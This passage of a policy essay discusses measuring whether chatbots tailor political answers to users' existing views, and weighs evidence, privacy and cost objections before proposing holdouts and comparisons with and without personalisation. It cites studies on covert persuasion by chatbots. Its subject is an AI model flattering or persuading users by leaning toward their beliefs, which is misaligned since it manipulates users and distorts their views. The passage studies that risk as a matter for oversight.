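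But the evidence of harm is still weak. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's views, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together. These findings are a good reason not to ban personalisation, but a weaker reason not to measure its effects, since neither study tested years of use with a chatbot that remembers its users.

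Privacy is a more serious objection. To compare users by prior opinion, a company has to ask about their politics or infer them, and EU data-protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data. A database built to detect political tailoring could also be used to tailor messages. Companies could limit this risk by surveying only volunteers, keeping their answers away from the teams that train and personalise the chatbot, and deleting individual records after the analysis.

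Cost is also a concern, especially for smaller companies. Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and resource-intensive, even though it involved only three teams and no experiments on users. Regulators could start by requiring the largest companies to compare answers with and without personalisation, which doesn't require opinion surveys. Only companies whose answers lean toward users' existing views would then have to run a holdout. This comparison would miss people who react in opposite ways to the same answer, so regulators might still want companies that pass it to run an occasional holdout.
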